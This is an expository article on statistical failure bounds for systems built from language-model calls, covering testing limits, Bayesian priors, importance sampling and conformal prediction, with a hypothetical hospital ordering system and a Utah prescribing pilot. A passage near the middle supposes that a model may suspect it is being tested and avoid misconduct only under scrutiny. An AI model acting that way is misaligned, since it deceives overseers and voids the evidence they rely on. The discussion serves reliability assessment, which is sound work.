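# Statistical guarantees for safety-critical systems built from unreliable model calls

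## What is a guarantee about a system made of model calls?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns text, some of which is wrong. A model call is one query to such a model and the output it returns. Most software built on language models makes many calls. It may split a task into steps, ask the same question several times and take a vote, pass a draft to a second model for checking, or run a separate program to detect problems. Where a mistake could injure someone, the people responsible want to know the failure rate of the whole system, which is the probability that its output is unacceptable on an input from real use. A statistical guarantee is an upper bound on the failure rate, together with the conditions under which the bound holds.

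Small error rates compound over many model calls. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. All 100 steps succeed with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so a system that needs every step to succeed fails about 63% of the time.

Multiplying the steps' success rates is valid only because of the "no bearing" clause. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the bounds that hold without it. If every step must be right, the chain's success rate lies between 1 minus the sum of the steps' failure rates and the success rate of the worst step. For these 100 steps, that range is 0 to 99%. The rate is 99% if all the steps fail on the same one run in a hundred, and 0% if no two steps ever fail on the same run, because every run then contains one failed step. So the per-step rate is weak evidence of the chain's reliability unless we also know how the failures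 coincide.

### Why a call is random, and why its errors also depend on the input

A model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable as it rises. A routine called the decoder draws the next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens. At T = 1 the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks a clarifying question with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. The probability of a denial rises to 0.079 at T = 2 and falls to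 0.001 at T = 0.5. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next one, a single unlikely draw can change the rest of the run.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder take the top-scoring token every time, but on ordinary servers the same prompt can still produce different outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 1,000 calls at temperature zero with the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. The calls produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

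The cause is that computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server, changes that order. When two tokens nearly tie, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 outputs then matched, though the new version ran more slowly. The problem persists in general use, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still treats it as a current problem for benchmarks, regression tests and generated code. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that outputs can also vary because a provider may replace the model behind a name without announcing it.

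Even if an engineer removes all this variation, a perfectly repeatable call will still be wrong on some inputs, and wrong every time. Suppose two invented models each get 10% of questions wrong. Model A has a 10% chance of error each time it answers any question, while Model B is always wrong on one question in ten and always right on the rest. The engineer can't tell them apart by asking each question once. If she asks each question twice, A is wrong both times on 1% of questions and B on 10%.

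*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) has names for the two ingredients. Prediction noise is the variation among answers to one question, and data noise comes from which questions happened to be in the sample. The law of total variance makes the total their sum. If p(x) is the chance of error on question x, and p̄ is its average, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] + Var[p(x)]

The left side is 0.09 for both invented models. All of it comes from the first term on the right for model A, and from the second term for model B.

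Real models fall between A and B. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models as agents, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider offers the setting. They scored consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0. (Model A would score 0.64 and model B would score 1.) Consistency was modest at best for every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. This inconsistency is less of a problem for anyone planning to retry or vote, because a vote can remove errors that occur on only some runs but not errors that recur on every run.

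### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The hope that redundancy can buy reliability is much older than language models. Its classic statement is by the mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956. The components are idealised switches, standing for vacuum tubes or neurons, and each misfires with probability ε whenever it acts. Von Neumann's first remedy is to build the machine three times, feed all three copies the same input, and pass their outputs to a "majority organ". This is one more component, which returns whatever at least two of its three inputs agree on and which also misfires with probability ε. If each copy is wrong with probability at most η, and the copies err independently, the result of the vote is wrong with probability at most

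ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The bound has a squared term because two copies must now fail together. With η = 1% and ε = 0.1%, it is 0.13%, much better than a single copy. Von Neumann also gives a bound of ε + 3η, which requires neither independence nor that the three inputs should agree. Here it is 3.1%, which is worse than having one copy. If the three copies always fail together, the actual error rate is 1.1%, so the system runs three copies and is slightly less reliable than one.

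Repeating the vote at every stage keeps errors in check only when ε is below 1/6. Above that, the output drifts towards a coin-flip. Below it, the error level settles near ε + 3ε², so components that fail 8% of the time yield a machine that fails about 10% of the time. It can never drop below ε, because a single fallible organ always delivers the final result. (A system that votes over model calls escapes this limit, since ordinary code counts the votes.)

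To make a system fail less often than its components, which each fail with probability ε, von Neumann replaced every wire with a bundle of N wires. He read the bundle as "yes" when at least 93% of its wires were on and as "no" when at most 7% were. With ε = 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3% of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 about twice in ten billion (three times, by a later editor's arithmetic). A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which von Neumann judged impractical with the technology of the day.

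These figures require the wires in a bundle to fail independently. Wires that branch from one wire always agree, so von Neumann placed a scrambling device between stages to mix them before the next vote. He says in the lectures that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on the state of the machine and on one another, but he assumes independence because it is simpler. Towards the end he calls even the constant ε unrealistic, since a component may well fail more often on some inputs than on others. This is the problem with model B. Systems of model calls have no equally simple scrambler, because asking a hard question again does not make it easier.

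### Independence and exchangeability

Two failures are independent when the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities, so learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Failures in repeated calls on one fixed prompt, each in a fresh context, are close to independent. The central assumption of *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) is that each call is an independent draw from a fixed distribution of outputs. If a call is wrong with probability q on that prompt, then k calls are all wrong with probability q^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows.

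That reasoning is sound for a single fixed prompt. But q varies from prompt to prompt, and nobody knows its value for a future prompt. Using the average q over all prompts instead can give the wrong result. Model B's average error rate is 10%, so the formula gives a 0.1% chance of three wrong answers in a row on a random question, but the actual chance is 10%.

Exchangeability is a weaker property and often a more plausible one. Outcomes are exchangeable when reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. If we put a randomly chosen question to a model three times, right-wrong-wrong is as likely as wrong-wrong-right, so the three outcomes are exchangeable. But they are not independent, because a wrong first answer is evidence that the question is hard.

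Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, applies this to repeated accept-or-reject checks on one answer, using de Finetti's theorem. Under the theorem, an exchangeable sequence that could continue indefinitely behaves as though an error rate were first drawn at random for the input and every outcome were then drawn independently at that rate. Han regards this as an idealisation like von Neumann's constant failure probability, since it reduces everything the checks have in common to one number.

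The same property lets us use old cases to estimate how likely the system is to err on a new one. If tomorrow's case could just as well have appeared anywhere among the labelled cases on file, the error rate on those cases is informative about tomorrow's. New users or a new model version can break this property even if the labelled cases stay the same.

### The five parts

A guarantee must specify what observation would count against it, and "the system is 99.9% reliable" does not. A usable statement has five parts.

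1. The event it bounds. This might be any wrong output, or only a wrong output that gets past the checks and reaches somebody.
2. The population of inputs. Normally this is the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the system meets in use. A benchmark is a different population.
3. The source of randomness. A probability is always over something: repeated sampling on one input, the arrival of inputs, the choice of test cases, or several of these at once. Aksu defines reliability over a random input and a random answer together.
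4. The confidence, meaning how often the testing procedure would yield a correct bound if someone repeated it.
5. The assumptions, for instance that the test cases are independent and that the provider has not changed the model.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of such a claim in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. An organisation's risk threshold is 0.25, testing and field data put the system's risk score at 0.18, and the system is therefore acceptable. The example only illustrates a form of argument, but that form omits almost all the information needed to judge the claim. If the score were a failure rate from 50 test cases, a system with a true failure rate of 0.25 would score 0.18 or lower about one time in six. The paper does warn that statistical arguments are sensitive to assumptions of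 independence and stationarity (that conditions stay the same over time).

Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, give a longer list for statistical claims of any kind: target, observation regime, assumptions, procedure, uncertainty, validation criterion, loss structure, governance and accountability. Their target corresponds roughly to the event and the population above, and their observation regime, the way the data came about, determines the source of randomness. The later items mostly concern decisions, such as whether one bad output in ten thousand is tolerable, which a failure bound cannot settle. On the second part, they note that without further information or assumptions, no algorithm can consistently recover a target that the data do not identify. For instance, tests on adults establish nothing about children without an assumption that connects the two.

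### Averages, groups and confidence

A marginal guarantee holds on average over all inputs, while a conditional guarantee holds for a given input or group of inputs. Suppose a system receives 950 routine inputs and 50 unusual ones, and fails on ten of the unusual ones. Its marginal failure rate is 1%, but its conditional failure rate is 0 on routine inputs and 20% on unusual ones. If unusual inputs become twice as common, the same system's marginal failure rate doubles to 2%.

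*CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant machine-learning components, maintains one guarantee per situation for detailed reasoning and aggregates them under the operational profile into one overall figure as a summary. Using both seems right, though each per-situation guarantee has less evidence behind it. Here the evidence about unusual inputs comes from 50 cases, not 1,000. Aksu also defines a stricter measure, worst-case reliability, which is the lowest success rate on any single input and is zero for model B.

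A guarantee such as "fails at most 1% of the time, with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities that people often confuse. The 1% is a limit on how often the system fails on its inputs, while the 95% describes the test procedure. If many teams ran the same procedure, about 95% of them would get a bound that was true. More testing can raise the confidence, but it doesn't change how often the system fails.

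A system that fails 1% of the time still has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of passing all of 100 independent tests. Passing all 100 therefore gives only 63% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%.

The same 63% appears in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which sets a detection threshold from a control sample and certifies a false-positive rate of 0.02%. That rate is correct as an average over all the control samples that could have been drawn. For the sample that was drawn, the true rate has only a 63% probability of being at or below 0.02%, so 0.02% is not a ceiling. The 63% recurs because (1 − 1/n)^n is close to 0.37 for any large n.

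### An invented example: medication orders

A hypothetical hospital system drafts medication orders from doctors' dictated notes. It sends a note and the patient's record to a language model several times, and each call returns a draft order with a drug, dose, route and frequency. Ordinary code compares the drafts and passes the most common one to a verifier, which is any check that accepts or rejects a candidate output. This verifier combines a second language model with a table of maximum doses and known interactions. The system sends accepted drafts to the ward and rejected ones to a pharmacist. A runtime monitor, a component that watches a system in operation, tracks corrections from nurses and pharmacists and switches the hospital to manual drafting if the corrections become too frequent.

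The guarantee should bound the probability that an order reaches the ward with the wrong drug, dose, route, frequency or patient. Bad drafts that the verifier stops don't count, because they are only an inconvenience. The population is all the orders this hospital writes, including those written at night or for the children's ward, in the proportions in which they occur. Randomness comes from which patients arrive, the model's sampling, and which past orders the hospital chose for its tests. The confidence depends on how many of those past orders a pharmacist has checked.

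The assumptions are the hard part of a guarantee. If a nurse enters a child's weight in pounds in a field meant for kilograms, every draft computes the dose from that weight, and the vote is unanimous. The second model reads the same record and accepts the dose. The dose is more than twice what it should be but still below the adult maximum in the table, and the monitor has no error to count until somebody on the ward notices.

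## How low a failure rate can testing demonstrate?

Suppose an engineer runs a system on n inputs, each an independent draw from real use, and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p, a clean run of that length has probability (1 − p)^n. She can rule out every p that would have made a clean run too surprising. If she sets the threshold for surprise at 5%, the largest rate she cannot rule out satisfies

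(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or about 2.996, rounded up, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. The 100 clean tests give 63% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, and 95% confidence that it is at most 3%.

Here n is the number of fresh inputs, not the number of calls. If a system like model B, which is always right or always wrong on a given question, makes 300 calls on 30 prompts without a failure, those calls count as only 30 trials. The upper limit on its failure rate is then nearly 10%, compared with 1% for 300 fresh inputs.

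Clopper and Pearson gave the general method, which also covers tests with failures, in *The Use of Confidence or Fiducial Limits Illustrated in the Case of the Binomial* (1934). After x failures in n trials, the upper limit p_U is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ_{k=0..x} C(n,k) p_U^k (1 − p_U)^(n−k) = 0.05

The lower limit solves the matching equation for x or more failures. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so five failures in 100 trials give an interval from 1.6% to 11.3%. When failures are rare, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five. Because failures come in whole numbers, these limits hold at least 95% of the time, and usually slightly more.

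Statistical guarantees from testing hold only if the engineer reports every test she ran. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials in a test. If she repeats the test after each failure without changing the system, up to 20 attempts in total, the system has a 64% chance of passing at least once.

### A worked case: prescribing in Utah

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes initial acne prescriptions, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported. The pilot has three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly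 and a physician reviews every case afterwards. From then on a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every escalation or side effect. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one approving physician, not two.)

If the physicians find no errors in 100 cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 2.95%, or about one patient in 34. After 500 error-free cases, the limit is 0.60%, or about one in 167.

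According to ABC News, however, the pilot requires only 95% agreement with physicians, along with no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, to move to the next stage. Five disagreements among 100 patients would meet the agreement target and leave an upper limit of 10.2% on the disagreement rate. The target is a reasonable filter for poor systems, since a system that physicians disagree with 10% of the time would meet it only about 6% of the time.

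The condition on adverse events is much weaker. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no serious harm among 100 patients, and a 61% chance among 500. That may be good enough for acne, but 500 patients would be weak evidence for a blood thinner. The acne system offers only topical treatments, excludes severe cases and, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways, so most of the assurance comes from those restrictions rather than the number of patients.

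Agreement can also be wrong. If a patient leaves an allergy off the questionnaire, the system and the physicians can all approve a cream that the patient is allergic to.

An earlier Utah pilot, for renewing prescriptions, required physicians to verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If they found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.2% for each class. Ten classes without failures would support a limit of 0.12% on their average rate, but one class could still fail 1% of the time. Counting by class requires more reviews but provides a conditional guarantee, one that holds within each class.

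### Targets in safety standards

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 means dangerous failures on 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands, and level 4 means 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. For a function that runs continuously, level 4 means 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. In civil aviation, the usual target for a failure condition that could destroy an aircraft is at most about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

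| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | IEC 61508, boundary between levels 1 and 2, per demand |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 | IEC 61508, strict end of level 4, per demand |
| 1 in a billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.7 billion | IEC 61508, strict end of level 4, per hour; catastrophic failures in aviation, per flight hour |

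In the bottom row, each trial is an hour of operation, so three billion trials would take about 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered shortening the tests by building several versions of the program, testing each to a modest level, and multiplying their failure rates. But showing that the versions fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as the whole system needs.

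Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes about the failure rate before the test, and updates it on the results. Take a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m are also clean is

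(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is about one half. A thousand hours of testing without failure therefore gives about an even chance of another thousand without failure, but only a small chance of a million. Anyone who is confident of a million hours after such a test must have been nearly as confident before it.

Both arguments concern what anyone can show by running software, and neither rules out very reliable software. The standards largely reflect this limit on testing. DO-178C, the aviation software guidance, prescribes development and checking activities according to how severe a failure would be, and assigns no failure rate to the software.

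Language models make it practical to run many more tests. A model call takes seconds and thousands can run in parallel, so 300,000 calls is an ordinary workload. Checking whether each output was right is still slow. In the invented hospital, a pharmacist who checks one draft order a minute would need five hours for the first row of the table, two and a half working years for the second, and 25,000 working years for the third.

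### What prior evidence adds

An engineer usually knows something about a system before testing it, such as how the developers built it or how a similar one performed. But a full prior distribution requires far more detail than she has, and at very low failure rates the details she invents can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), uses only what the assessor is willing to state and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose she is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most ε, and will say nothing more. She wants to claim that it is at most b, a looser figure. The least favourable prior consistent with her statement puts the 90% exactly at ε, and the other 10% just above b, where the claim is false but a clean test is still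 as likely as possible. After n clean trials, with θ standing for her 90%, her confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

With ε at 1 in 10,000 and b at 1%, she reaches 95% after 76 clean trials, against 299 without the prior. (Her 95% is a degree of belief, while the other describes the test procedure.)

The method adds almost no confidence for tiny failure rates, as Littlewood and Strigini also found for testing. Suppose b is one in a billion and ε is zero, so that she is 90% sure the system is perfect. A million clean trials raise her confidence from 90% to only 90.01%. The safety claim therefore rests almost entirely on whatever justified the initial 90%.

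HIP-LLM, a method from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, applies a related idea to language models. It replaces the single prior with a range of priors and reports the range of conclusions. Their introductory example is a coin that lands heads three times in ten. With Beta(α, β) priors, a standard family of distributions for an unknown probability, and with α and β each anywhere from 1 to 3, the estimated chance of heads runs from 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper prints a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which leaves out the extreme combinations.)

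The full method divides a model's work into domains, such as coding, and the domains into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Subdomains within a domain share a prior, so a good result on one raises the estimate for the others, which helps where data are scarce. The method then combines the subdomain estimates, weighted by the operational profile, into an estimate for each domain and for the whole model. The output is a band of distributions, either for the failure rate or for the probability of completing the next n tasks without a failure.

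Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat separate domains as independent and assume that every task starts in a session with no memory of earlier ones, which excludes agents that carry context from task to task. Their experiments used four benchmarks on which the models scored between 42% and 91%, so the results demonstrate the method at failure rates far above any safety target. In one of their examples, an assessor's prior carries as much weight as 30 to 100 observations. A prior of that size would substantially affect an estimate based on 300 trials but would hardly change one based on 300,000.

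### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

Nearly all random tests use inputs that the system handles correctly, so estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes some ten million trials. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999% success), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to make such estimates with fewer trials.

The experiment used nine school maths problems, with names, objects and numbers replaced by blanks that each had a list of permitted values. Filling in the blanks gives about 100,000 versions of each problem, and a formula supplies the right answer to each version, so marking is automatic. The three small models tested were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each trial was a majority vote over K answers to one version, and a wrong majority or a tie counted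 as a failure.

The failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about mixing sugar and water in a given ratio, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the water term was 1, often because the model needlessly converted cups to teaspoons. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one, the model miscalculated two sevenths of 84 as 12. In a problem about fruit fields, 81% of Gemini's failures occurred when the field size was 35.

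The pattern was weaker in other cases. Kim and colleagues measured clustering with the total variation distance, which is 0 if failures are spread evenly over a blank's values and approaches 1 if they all fall on one value among many. The most uneven blank in each problem usually scored above 0.6, but for Gemini on a popcorn problem it scored only 0.21.

Voting generally sharpened the clusters because it removes only intermittent errors. On a problem about fog crossing a city, Qwen's score rose from 0.63 with four votes to 0.91 with sixteen.

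If failures cluster, it pays to test where they are and then correct for having done so. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which works like this:

1. Start with a sampling distribution Q that gives every value of every blank the same probability.
2. Draw a batch of versions from Q, run the model on them, and keep the failures.
3. Shift Q part of the way towards the values that occur in those failures.
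4. Repeat, ten times in this study, and finally mix Q with the original even distribution P, so that every version keeps some chance of selection.

The estimate of the failure rate is then

(1/N) Σ f(Z_i) P(Z_i) / Q(Z_i)

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If Q makes a version 20 times as likely as P does, a failure on that version counts for one twentieth. This weighting is called importance sampling, and it gives the right answer on average whatever Q is, provided Q can reach every failure.

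The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the fruit-field problem with sixteen votes. With four votes on the same problem, the saving was only 1.06-fold, or almost none. Across the 17 model-problem pairs that still showed failures at the largest number of votes, the median saving was about 4.6-fold and the second largest was 17-fold (with a tenth of the final samples coming from P). A several-fold saving is useful, but it isn't enough to make a failure rate of one in a billion demonstrable by testing.

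The estimates distinguish between models that would all get a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark. On one problem with sixteen votes, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen.

The lowest failure rate Kim and colleagues estimated from actual failures was 0.017%, well above the 0.001% implied by the "five nines" in the title. Only pairs with no failures reached that level, and for those the study reports a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 0.00053%. This is 5.3/n for n of one million, with 5.3 in place of 3 because the interval is two-sided and 99%. The limit looks too low because the million votes were resampled from stored answers to about 100,000 versions rather than collected in fresh trials. Counting versions instead of votes would make the limit ten times higher.

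The search can't help with a system that never fails in testing, because Q changes only when a batch contains a failure. It may also settle on one cluster of failures and miss another. And it requires an input space that can be written as a list of blanks, with known probabilities and known right answers. Parts of the hospital's problem fit that description, such as drug, dose, age and weight. If the engineer includes the unit of weight as a blank, the search should find the pounds-for-kilograms error quickly. If she doesn't think of it, every version will use kilograms, so the search will miss the error and give a precise but wrong estimate.

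### When test inputs differ from real ones

Every limit so far applies only to the distribution that supplied the test inputs. The same model can have a very different failure rate when the mix of inputs changes. In HIP-LLM's benchmark scores, GPT-4o answered 91% of yes/no reading questions correctly but only 55% of multiple-choice ones. Its failure rate would be about 13% if nine in ten questions were yes/no, and about 41% if nine in ten were multiple-choice.

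A limit from testing can sometimes be adjusted to apply in use. If no input is more than r times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in testing. Suppose children's orders make up 2% of the hospital's tests and 10% of its real orders, and no kind of order is under-represented by a larger factor. Then r is 5, and 3,000 trials without a failure support a limit of 0.5% instead of 0.1%. But if some kind of order on the wards could never have occurred in the tests, r is infinite and this method gives no limit.

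A test can also differ from real use because the model may suspect that it is being tested. Suspicion may not change its behaviour, and probably wouldn't affect a slip in arithmetic, but a model might avoid misconduct while it expects scrutiny. On the most pessimistic reading, only trials without suspicion count as evidence about real use. If a model suspected a test in 950 of 1,000 clean trials, only 50 would count, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 5.8%. To identify those 50, the engineer would have to rely on the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and this kind of oversight may be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests of models, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

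One remedy is to test on live inputs and hold the outputs back until someone has checked them, as the first stage in Utah does. The hospital could run its drafting system alongside its doctors without using its drafts. At 1,000 orders a day, it would need 300 days without an error to support an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the error rate. A pharmacist would have to check every order, and neither the model nor the mix of patients could change during that time.

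## What does conformal prediction guarantee about a language model's output?

In conformal prediction, the engineer chooses a tolerable failure rate, α, and the method uses labelled cases to find a setting that achieves it. The setting is usually a threshold that controls how many answers, or how much of one answer, the system returns. Testing, by contrast, measures the failure rate of a system whose settings are already fixed.

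The idea is easiest to follow when the possible answers form a short list. Suppose the hospital's model must fill in the route by which a patient takes a drug, such as oral, intravenous or intramuscular, and gives each route a probability. The system returns a set of routes rather than only the most probable one, and the engineer wants the set to contain the right route at least 90% of the time. That percentage is the coverage, and α is 10%.

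She holds back a calibration set, here n past orders for which a pharmacist has recorded the right route, and proceeds as follows.

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a case. Here it is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the route.
2. Compute the score of the right answer in each of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
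4. For a new case, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 200 cases and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 180.9, so the threshold is the 181st smallest score. If that score is 0.83, the system returns every route to which the model assigns a probability of at least 17%. Statisticians call the method split conformal prediction because the calibration cases are separate from the training cases.

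### Why the coverage is at least 1 − α

The right answer in the new case also has a score, which is still unknown. If the 200 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201 among all the scores (ignoring ties). It is at or below the 181st-lowest calibration score whenever it ranks among the lowest 181 of the 201, which has probability 181/201, or 90.05%. Using the 180th-lowest score would give 180/201, or 89.55%, which is just too low.

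In general, the coverage is k/(n + 1). *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses this argument to prove that coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 200 cases and a 90% target, the upper bound is 90.5%, so the method rarely exceeds the target by much.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. If the model is poor, right answers get bad scores, so the threshold rises and the sets grow. Even a useless model can reach 90% coverage by returning nearly every route. But the engineer must choose the scoring rule before she looks at the calibration cases. If she adjusts the rule to suit them, their scores will no longer resemble those of new cases.

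The size of the calibration set limits how small α can be, because position k has to exist. With 200 cases, α cannot go below 1/201, or about 0.5%. A target of 1 in 100,000 needs 99,999 labelled cases. A test that shows the same rate with 95% confidence needs 299,572 error-free trials, about three times as many. The conformal guarantee needs fewer cases but is weaker, because it doesn't come with that 95% confidence.

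### Coverage with confidence, and losses other than right or wrong

The 90% is an average over both new cases and calibration sets. The hospital draws one calibration set and may use its threshold for months. When the scores have no ties, the long-run coverage of a threshold from 200 independent cases follows a Beta(181, 20) distribution, with a mean of 90.05% and a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. About 47% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and 5% give coverage below about 86.4%.

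Learn Then Test, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds the missing confidence. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, apply it to right-or-wrong outcomes in this way. For each candidate setting, the null hypothesis is that the failure rate exceeds the tolerated rate ε. If f of the n calibration cases fail at that setting, the p-value is

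P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ f)

The p-value is the chance of seeing so few failures if the true rate were ε. If it is at most δ, the engineer can use the setting with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is at most ε. With 200 cases, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, she can accept a setting with up to 12 failures, because 12 failures give a p-value of 0.032 and 13 give 0.057. The ordinary conformal threshold allows 19 failures among the same 200 cases, so requiring 95% confidence lowers the limit by seven.

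Trying many settings increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. To correct for this, she can divide δ by the number of settings, which for ten settings lowers the number of failures allowed from 12 to 9. Or she can test the settings in an order chosen beforehand, using the full 5% for each test, and stop at the first that does not pass. Sometimes no setting passes, and she has none to deploy.

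Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2024, bounds an expected loss instead of a probability. Suppose each case has a loss L between 0 and 1 that can only stay the same or rise as the threshold λ becomes more permissive. The engineer takes the most permissive λ for which

(1 + Σ L_i(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. The expected loss on that case is then at most α, again averaged over calibration sets.

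If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the rule allows 19 failures in 200 at α = 0.1, the same number as the 181st score allows. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) proves this version by ranking cases by the first threshold at which each one fails. If the new case fails at the chosen λ, its first failing threshold must be among the 20 lowest of the 201, which under exchangeability has probability at most 20/201.

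Very different patterns of harm can have the same expected loss. Suppose the loss on a medication order is the share of its five fields that are wrong. A bound of 2% allows one wrong field in one of every ten orders, or five wrong fields in one of every fifty. Learn Then Test can also handle graded losses if the engineer replaces the binomial p-value. It doesn't require the loss to move in one direction, so it can tune several thresholds together, whereas conformal risk control in this form needs a loss that only rises.

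### Sampling until the set probably contains a right answer

This procedure does not work for free text. Step 4 is impossible because nobody can score every possible discharge summary, and "the right answer" in step 2 is ambiguous because a patient's case has many acceptable summaries. Researchers have found several ways around these problems, but each bounds the probability of a different event, so a figure of "90% coverage" is uninformative until we know which event it refers to.

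Quach and colleagues replaced the list of labels with samples from the model. They assume a function that checks whether an answer to a calibration prompt is acceptable. The system draws answers one at a time and adds each to the set unless its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to an answer already there. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set passes a threshold, or after 20 samples. Learn Then Test chooses the thresholds for quality, similarity and stopping together.

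Conformal prediction can bound how often a set of sampled answers contains no acceptable answer. With confidence 1 − δ over the choice of calibration prompts, this happens on at most a fraction ε of new prompts. A fixed number of samples would not be enough, because the chance that a sample is right differs from prompt to prompt.

Calibration cannot produce right answers that the model never gives. Model B is always wrong on one question in ten, so no stopping rule can raise its coverage above 90%. If the engineer asked for 95% coverage, Learn Then Test would almost always find no setting that works.

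The experiments used a small image-to-text model for chest X-ray reports, T5-XL for news summaries and LLaMA-13B for trivia questions. The average failure rate over 100 trials stayed at or below the target. For X-rays, though, a program assigned 14 diagnostic labels to the model's report and to a radiologist's, and counted the model's report as acceptable if the labels matched. The X-ray guarantee therefore concerns agreement between two sets of automatic labels.

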